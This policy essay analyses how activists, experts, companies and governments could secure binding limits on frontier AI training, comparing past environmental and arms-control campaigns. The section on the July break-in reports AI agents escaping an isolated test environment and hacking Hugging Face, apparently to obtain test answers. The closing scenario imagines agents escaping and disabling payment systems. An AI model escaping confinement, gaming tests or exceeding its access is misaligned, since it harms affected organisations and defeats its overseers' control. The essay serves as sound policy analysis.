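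Extinction also came last in an American study that used a different method. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 people in October 2025 with 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each of 15 screens showed four messages, and respondents picked the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely. Each person saw every message about three times on average. Respondents could not call every message important, as they could on a rating scale.

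Of the six themes, jobs scored highest and children came second, with the most consistent results. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Environmental harm, which did best in the British trial, was not tested. In focus groups people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. That may help explain why jobs did much worse in the British trial.

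Both experiments are weak evidence of whether people would join a campaign, because choosing a message on a screen, or even signing a petition, takes much less effort. With three messages per theme, one badly worded message can also lower a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health in the American study. The extinction messages may have been affected in a similar way.

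Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score to psychology, arguing that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience of an AI takeover. The nuclear freeze campaign is an awkward exception, since it drew huge crowds. The paper's explanation is that opponents of nuclear weapons could draw on memories of the Second World War and pictures of Hiroshima. This is a fair point, but it implies that an abstract danger can become a popular cause once people have seen something like it happen. Both experiments took place before the AI break-ins of summer 2026, which gave campaigners real events to describe.

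A third trial suggests that fear is not the main thing missing. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of message about protest rights on 3,493 British adults. Every kind improved attitudes, but only examples of successful protests made more people click through to a petition or a tool for contacting their representative, an increase of two percentage points. Those examples improved attitudes the least. The trial used more than 30 texts for each kind of message, so the result does not depend on the wording of any one text. Nobody has yet shown the same effect for AI, but 73% of Britons think protest rarely or never makes a difference, which would discourage campaigners on any subject.

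Public alarm about one harm can lead to a law that covers many. In Britain the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, campaigned against the online material she had seen, and in 2022 a coroner found that it had contributed to her death. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023. The act covers far more than such material, and the government extended it to AI chatbots after one of them, Grok, made sexual images of real people. Concern for child safety won the act support in several parties, and the act remains in force despite a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures. However, it governs products sold in Britain, and protecting children there gives no rival state a military advantage.

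### The crops Europe refused

European campaigners against genetically modified crops stopped a technology that a powerful industry was selling. In the mid-1980s most Europeans did not know what genetic modification was. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65% in France, from 51 to 81% in Greece and from 33 to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had already approved, and supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any more crops, and new approvals stopped for several years. In 2018 Europe grew roughly 100,000 hectares of these crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

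Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep drew public attention to genetically modified crops, although neither had much to do with them. Both made people suspicious of tampering with nature and of official reassurance, just as shiploads of modified soya began to arrive. The protests were mostly small, but newspapers gave a great deal of space to stunts such as the occupation of an office of the seed company Monsanto by activists dressed as superheroes. Consumer groups, churches and farmers joined the environmentalists.

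The campaign against genetically modified crops is the clearest case so far of campaigners winning limits without expert support, because the main scientific academies found no evidence that the approved crops were more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones. It is strong evidence against the idea that public mobilisation works only when it grows out of a scientific consensus. It also gives PauseAI some reason to think that 300 people can be enough to matter.

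The European campaigners had two advantages that AI campaigners lack. Green parties and other allies sat in several governments, while few ministers anywhere support a pause on AI. Each country could also act alone and then block approvals for the whole Union, so companies came to accept strict common rules in place of differing national ones. American states also have differing rules on AI, but the industry is asking the federal government to override them.

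The crop campaign also had an easier goal. Shoppers lost almost nothing by refusing modified food, and Europe didn't need American farmers to stop growing it. A European ban on training frontier AI would leave American and Chinese companies free to continue, and Europe would still face the danger PauseAI fears.

### The case against a movement

Leicht wrote in September 2025 that building a popular movement for AI safety would probably do more harm than good. He reasons that arguments about losing control of AI have never drawn crowds, so a movement would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Those causes are easier to campaign on, and he expects them to dominate the movement. Politicians could then satisfy it with popular measures that do nothing about catastrophic risk.

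The protests of 2026 partly support his view. Pull The Plug's list of grievances does not mention extinction, and people who live near a data centre may be satisfied if it moves elsewhere. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist now working in AI, who fears that passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm any alliance.

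PauseAI requires each national group to accept a charter and can withdraw the right to use its name from any group that departs from the charter. Da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI also avoids general hostility to AI and will not ally with groups it expects to foster violence. These rules protect PauseAI's message, but they do not apply to the much larger opposition forming outside it, and enforcing them more strictly is likely to keep PauseAI smaller.

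Other campaigners would accept combining extinction risk with other causes. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the groups that take part will shape the law. Extinction ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so it may need other causes to reach the agenda. This is a strong reply to people who want safety experts to stay out of popular politics, but it does not answer Leicht's warning that the resulting law might address the other causes without limiting dangerous systems.

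Leicht also argues that useful AI policy keeps changing, while movements cannot easily change their demands. A demand for a pause at the level of GPT-4, or for a fixed threshold of training computation, would now be unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design because everybody could count the deaths, but nobody can see whether the risk from AI has fallen. Da Rui and Fournes reply that a movement needs one clear demand and that experts can work out the details. The treaty record supports this division of work, because protesters rarely wrote the numerical limits. Leicht's point about measurement is harder to answer, because AI campaigners have no figure comparable to the climate strikers' 1.5°C.

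His most original objection is that donor funding can undermine a campaign's credibility. Politicians care about 5,000 activists because they assume many more people share their views. If donors recruited and paid for those activists, that assumption is unfounded, and opponents can use the funding to discredit genuine public concern as well. PauseAI asks the AI safety community for funds, so the charge would be easy to make. But the investor Marc Andreessen already dismisses warnings about AI as propaganda paid for with "dark money", so campaigners would probably face the accusation whether or not they organised. Volunteers who turn up month after month are also harder to dismiss than a burst of telephone calls.

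Campaigners on both sides of the argument fear polarisation. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI, told Transformer that climate change had become a party issue in the United States and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs". For now the opposition includes both Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, a wider political range than most American causes have. That range could narrow quickly if one party adopted the issue as its own.

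Violence is the gravest danger. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that authorities linked to a member of Stop AI, a protest group. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he allegedly tried to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto with the names and addresses of other AI executives. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence after the November threat, and PauseAI "unequivocally" condemned the attack on Altman's home.

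Thirty-four messages on a server that anyone can join do not show that PauseAI encouraged him. Leicht worries that the public will not make such distinctions, and will associate every researcher and policy group working on AI safety with a movement's worst moments. Researchers who study protest have found that radicals sometimes help moderates. Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain's unpopular road blockades with raising the profile of home insulation, which let more moderate groups win changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen when people see the radicals and moderates as separate. In AI safety, the campaigners and the experts often share donors, so they would be difficult to separate.

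Transformer argues that organising may make attacks less likely because it gives angry people something else to do. It notes that decades of climate activism did not bring a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is loose, but the arrested man had written online about death and existential risk, and those ideas circulate in books and essays with or without a movement. Some social media users with no connection to AI safety celebrated the attack, so the anger also exists outside the campaigns.

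Leicht recommends narrow groups instead of a broad movement, with each group speaking for people who share a particular interest, such as artists on copyright or young people on child safety. His model is Encode, and its part in California's law supports his view, as does the speed with which legislators responded to parents. But parents, artists and workers have no particular reason to ask for an international cap on training, and politicians would know that they had not joined these groups to get one.

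## What combination could bring binding limits on frontier AI

A legal cap on training frontier AI would have to pass the same six stages as earlier limits: putting the danger on the agenda, winning a first national law, changing the companies' position, writing a treaty that officials can verify, getting states to ratify it, and tightening it afterwards. No single group carried out all six for acid rain, ozone or climate. The table shows who contributed most at each stage, and who could do so for AI.

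| Stage | Acid rain | Ozone | Climate | AI: United States | AI: China | AI: Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Scientists, then a news magazine | Scientists and campaign lawyers | Scientists, later school strikers | Scientists and departing company staff | Scientists close to the state, Xi Jinping | Scientists and campaign groups |
| First national law | West German voters and the Greens | American regulators, lawyers and shoppers | British campaigners and experts | State legislators, then Congress | Ministries | Already passed, without a cap |
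| Companies' position | Cheap scrubbers, existing national limits | Threat of regulation, then substitutes | Little change among fossil fuel companies | A federal law that also binds rivals | Orders from the state | Risk of losing the European market |
| Treaty text and verification | Diplomats, monitoring scientists, modellers | Diplomats, lawyers, officials | Diplomats | Officials and government testers | State institutes | Governments behind the September 2026 call |
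| Ratification | Governments, without the United States | A unanimous Senate | Senate opposed Kyoto, no vote on Paris | 67 senators, or an ordinary law | The party leadership | National parliaments |
| Later tightening | Modellers | Expert panels and majority votes | Voters, mainly in Europe | Voters in both parties | Experts, and proof of American compliance | Experts, courts and voters |

The order of the stages matters too. West Germany and the United States each put binding limits on their own industries first, and their companies then wanted foreign competitors bound as well. The American government signed the Kyoto Protocol with no domestic limit in place, and no large American industry needed the treaty.

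AI has reached the stage of national law in all three places, but no law caps how capable a model may become. China has binding rules on generative AI services and on labelling AI-made content, which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite as ways to reduce the risks. These rules cover what companies offer to the public but not how they train models. European law puts duties on the developers of large models and, as Scholefield and colleagues point out, keeps AI systems that break its rules off the European market. The European Union could use that power much as the Montreal Protocol's members used their ban on CFC imports, but it may not want to. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the British institute Chatham House, describes the Union as retreating from safety towards "competitiveness", partly for fear of an American backlash.

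### Sixty-seven senators

The American president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. When all 100 vote, 67 must agree, so 34 can block it. Those 34 could come from the 17 least populous states, which hold less than 8% of the population. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty on AI would need many votes from both.

In 1999 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty got 48 votes in the US Senate. In 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on refrigerants by 69 to 27, five votes more than it needed, although American manufacturers supported it and no country's military depended on refrigerants. A treaty capping frontier AI would start with far more opponents than Kigali had.

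Congress can also approve an international agreement by ordinary law, which takes a majority in each chamber and, in practice, 60 senators to end debate. Congress approved the 1972 freeze on missile launchers this way, while the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed the same day, went to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. A 1961 law bars the president from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without one of these two forms of approval. Opponents of an AI agreement would probably argue that frontier models count as armaments.

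A president can sign alone if existing law allows the country to comply. George H. W. Bush made the 1991 acid rain agreement with Canada after Congress had amended the Clean Air Act, and Barack Obama joined a convention on mercury in 2013 without a Senate vote.

The best route for AI seems to be for Congress to pass a law that limits training or lets an agency halt it, and for the president then to make an agreement with China and other countries whose terms the law already meets. A later president could leave the agreement, but the law would bind companies until Congress repealed it. By contrast, George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate, which had approved it. A law that needs 60 Senate votes could therefore last longer than a treaty that needs 67, though a hostile administration might enforce the law weakly.

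The main objection to a domestic law is that it would let China take the lead in AI. Congress could answer by making the limit take effect only when China adopts a comparable one that outsiders can verify. This would give Beijing a veto over an American safety law, but it might be the only version that 60 senators would accept.

Leaders can also act in parallel without a written agreement. In the autumn of 1991, Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. Leaders can make such announcements quickly and without a vote, but the announcements are not legally binding.

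### What could move Beijing

American voters can at least lobby their senators. Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out, and the government does not let independent groups build a national campaign. Public anger still sometimes influences policy there. After heavy smog in Beijing in January 2013 caused an outcry online, the government published a clean-air plan that September, with targets for the worst regions. But people were breathing that smog, and China could clean it up without trusting a rival. The public cannot see a dangerous training run, and a Chinese limit on such runs would achieve little unless the United States kept to it too.

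The Chinese leadership would have to want a limit for its own reasons, and there is some sign that it might. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Two days later the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

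Xi's support for safeguards has required little sacrifice so far. A trailing country gains most when the leading one slows down, and nobody has yet asked Chinese developers to stop anything.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the American treasury secretary, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That goes further than the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also discussed superintelligence without defining it.

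Chinese scientists could supply some of the pressure that voters supply elsewhere, by persuading the leadership that an AI system nobody controls threatens the party's own power. Soviet scientists had a similar route to influencing their leaders. A treaty could also offer China advanced chips, under inspection, in return for accepting a limit. It could not threaten to cut off the best chips, as the Montreal Protocol threatened to cut off CFCs to countries that stayed out, because Washington already withholds them. According to BigGo Finance, Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. The offer would resemble the fund that brought China and India into the ozone agreement, but an American government would be giving its rival the thing it has tried hardest to deny.

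Inspection is a harder problem. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept rules that let third parties see confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training processes. They think the United States is just as unlikely to sign, because it can regulate its own industry whenever it chooses and currently prefers not to.

### A few producers and no substitute

Five firms dominated CFC production, and the leading AI developers are also few. This is the best reason to expect the ozone case to be a useful guide, because a small group of companies can change its position quickly and officials have few sites to watch.

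The first difference is that DuPont could sell its customers another chemical that did the same job. An AI company barred from training a stronger model has no such replacement, but it could keep selling its existing models and save the cost of training new ones. An invented example shows how this affects its incentives. Suppose that companies A and B each sell 100 worth of services a year and spend 30 on serving customers, a cost that rises and falls with sales, and 50 on training a better model. If A alone stops training, 80 of its sales move to B.

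| | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep training | 20 | 20 |
| Only A stops | 14 | 76 |
| Both stop | 70 | 70 |

A loses by stopping alone, but both gain by stopping together. Once they have agreed to stop, though, each would gain more by secretly continuing (76 instead of 70). Company leaders can therefore sincerely ask for a collective limit while they keep racing, and a voluntary agreement would be fragile. A developer outside the agreement, such as one in China, would take B's place in the middle row. The example leaves out investors, who have paid for growth and may not want a company to stop improving its product.

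The second and more serious difference is the military stakes. Governments lost nothing they needed for defence by giving up CFCs. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers is a closer comparison, and both sides kept improving their missiles within that limit. AI developers could likewise keep improving their models under a cap on computation, because more efficient methods produce a stronger model from the same number of operations.

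### The companies as a third force

Neither Haas's theory nor PauseAI's deals much with companies that ask for restraint. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort. On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the industry slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Huamani (2026) describes both episodes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

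Amodei offered, with immediate effect, to give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops at Anthropic so that they could watch its safety work from the inside. Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also describes three agreements with rival governments that Amodei ranked by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared system for testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be hardest. Only the speed limit would restrain the development of stronger models. Amodei argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage.

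The companies could have slowed down without any of this. But they were competing with one another, the White House wanted to stay ahead of China, and Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for very large share sales, although OpenAI said it would not go public that year. Their position is what we would expect from the invented example, so their support is credible as a request for a law but is only a weak promise to slow down without one.

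Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all such customers. They argue that rivals break antitrust law if they agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would require. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate "or at least enable" the talks, while Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption.

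Whatever its merits, the suit gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the companies apart and a reluctant company an excuse. It also makes legislation the safest way for the companies to slow down together. NRDC's lawsuits similarly made a treaty look better to Reagan's cabinet than the alternative, although these plaintiffs are suing to stop collective restraint.

The best evidence of what Anthropic would accept in law is a bill it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Congress already had the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes that act as a plan for audits and transparency reports. Hashim (2026) compares the two bills in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Both would require outside evaluators to assess developers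 for catastrophic risk and would override state laws on frontier AI. FRONTIER would require the evaluators to meet standards and hold a licence, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least troublesome audit.

Anthropic's draft would also make a dangerous model hard to stop. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators and would weigh the harm an order might do to the developer and its users. The draft would allow an order only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). State courts and legislatures could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

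Hashim wants stronger rules, but he thinks the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, AI systems that escape confinement and AI that automates AI research. He thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from a government that had already targeted it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the bill after the backlash.

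DuPont accepted the principle of a limit long before it accepted a strict one, and officials and lawyers, not DuPont, wrote the Montreal Protocol's limits and trade clause. Company support can make an AI law possible, but the way the Protocol was drafted suggests that legislators should not let the companies write it.

### Did the July break-in work as a focusing event?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw (see Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over some two and a half days, apparently to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and reached five customer datasets. In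 late September Fortune reported that agents had escaped again and that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time.

The break-in cannot explain everything that followed. The FRONTIER Act reached the House two days after OpenAI's announcement, but its sponsors had circulated a draft in June. The company leaders spoke out seven weeks after the break-in, just after Coxon's resignation. The break-in's clearest effect was on officials. The leaders who asked for mandatory testing in September cited AI systems that had broken into real computer systems, and Hashim thinks the summer's incidents and the warnings from employees made stronger state laws imminent.

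As with the ozone hole, the public learned of the break-in from specialists, because nobody outside the two companies could see it. It quickly drew political attention but had led to no binding international limit by early December.

The Chatham House paper, published four months earlier, helps explain why. Wilkinson and colleagues compared the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic. They concluded that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is undeniable, it hurts all the major powers alike, the relevant experts already have authority, and institutions exist to respond. The pandemic was vast, but governments disputed its origin, blamed each other and had only a weak World Health Organization to turn to.

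The July attack meets the condition on cause, because OpenAI admitted what had happened. Security specialists also have authority in their field. But an American company's agents attacked one platform and did limited damage, so Beijing could treat the attack as an American failure. The international institutions had no power to act on it.

The most concrete response came on 16 November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. He alleges that the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. Bonta called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that every major AI company faces the same problem, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened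 its safeguards.

Bonta seeks a penalty of 2,500 dollars for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted every incident as one violation by both, 80 incidents would come to 400,000 dollars, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though courts can count violations in ways that produce much larger totals. The request for a court order matters more, since a judge could forbid practices that no legislature has banned. The order would bind only OpenAI, but judging by NRDC's suits, a company under such an order might soon want its rivals bound too.

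### Agreements written before the crisis

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole. The same interval after the July announcement would end in November 2028, but Hashim reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI could be fully improving itself in 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also complains that politics moves slowly, comparing governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

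Wilkinson and colleagues propose saving time by drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties now, for governments to adopt when a crisis makes agreement possible. States would settle a treaty's scope, main duties and compliance system in advance. The rest would be made of separate parts, so that negotiators could choose those that fit the crisis, and existing bodies would enforce the treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues also propose that states agree on red lines that trigger a response, give public testing institutes formal emergency powers, and connect officials through an equivalent of the Cold War hotline. Companies would build ways to shut models down quickly.

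Their precedent is the Kigali Amendment, whose draft was ready years before governments agreed to it. It shows that a prepared text can speed up agreement, but Kigali did not follow a crisis, so Chernobyl is a better test. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted conventions on warning other states and sending help, based on guidelines the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published. Those conventions required states to report accidents but did not limit reactors. If governments have only a notification agreement ready when an AI crisis comes, they will probably adopt that.

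Scholefield and colleagues offer something closer to a limit, which they call a conditional AI safety treaty. It would work as follows.

1. National AI safety institutes set a threshold of training computation and revise it as methods improve.
2. Above the threshold, public auditors examine each model during development, with access to its inner workings.
3. Accredited private firms audit the developer's security and management.
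4. If the institutes judge the risk unacceptable, the state must make sure that development pauses.
5. Governments verify compliance by tracking chips, requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, and inspecting sites.

The treaty would also cover military models, and both the United States and China would have to join. Its best feature is that negotiators would not have to agree on a permanent numerical limit. They would leave the number to experts, as the Montreal Protocol's members partly did with their assessment panels.

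AI safety institutes' tests cannot yet certify that a model is safe. Because of secrecy, each institute would probably examine only its own country's models in depth, so the United States would have to accept China's verdict on Chinese models. Compliance would also be hard to verify. Scholefield and colleagues think the most feasible ways to check it are, in order, customs and financial records, satellites, inspections and devices built into chips. Finding out what chips are doing, and not just where they are, requires the harder methods.

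Another proposal includes an incentive for states to join. A new international organisation would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade clause, and it would work only if the largest producers joined first.

### If experts act alone

If the UN panel, the testing institutes and the scientists' dialogues carry on but no organised constituency forms, they could probably get the incident channel working and win a ban on helping people make biological weapons. They might do better in Beijing than in Washington, because they need to persuade fewer people there.

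The effort would stall before Congress passed a law that could stop a company. An institute would report an alarming result, the developer would dispute it, and members of Congress would have little to lose by waiting. The clearest evidence for this scenario would be a developer continuing to train a model after a public finding that it was too dangerous to develop further. Weaker evidence would be a UN framework that still contained only promises a year after António Guterres asked for one. The scenario would look too pessimistic if Congress gave an agency the power to halt training while few voters ranked AI among their main concerns.

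### If a movement acts alone

A large movement without an agreed text would win the measures politicians can grant quickly: halts on data centres, protections for children and perhaps a state or European ban on training above some fixed amount of computation. It could succeed without expert agreement, as the campaign against genetically modified crops did.

A mass movement alone would stall first over the treaty's text and then over China's participation. A fixed threshold would soon cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and a ban in one country would not stop its rivals from training models, just as the United States kept testing nuclear weapons after Gorbachev halted Soviet tests. It would be evidence for this outcome if protests grew and several countries passed AI laws while the world's largest training runs kept growing or moved abroad. The best evidence against it would be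 China answering an American pause with one of its own.

### If both are ready when something goes wrong

Suppose instead that officials from several countries, including some from Washington and Beijing, have agreed on a draft, and that campaigners have organised voters in 30 or more states, enough to press 60 senators. Then AI agents escape from a developer and disable payment systems in the United States, Europe and China for two days. Testing institutes establish the cause within a week. Trump and Xi, or their successors, announce matching halts to the largest training runs. Congress turns the American halt into law, on condition that China's continues, and China issues its own order. The US president then signs an agreement that the American law already satisfies. The companies support the agreement because it binds their rivals.

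Even then the agreement might stall over verification, because inspectors would need to know what a data centre is computing. The halt on nuclear tests that began in 1958 rested on parallel announcements, and it ended in 1961 while negotiators were still arguing about inspections. An incident that hurt only one power would be less likely to bring an agreement, because the others could blame that power and carry on, as governments did over COVID-19.

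Much of the evidence for this scenario would appear before any incident. American and Chinese officials would be working on a common draft, at least one testing institute would have the legal power to stop a model, and voters would be writing to their legislators about training limits as well as data centres. In July 2026, neither the draft nor the legal power was ready. After an incident, the test would be whether governments took up the draft within weeks and whether the halt survived a change of president. If an attack that disabled payments on three continents led only to another declaration, then probably no pressure from experts or campaigners could get the United States and China to accept a binding limit.
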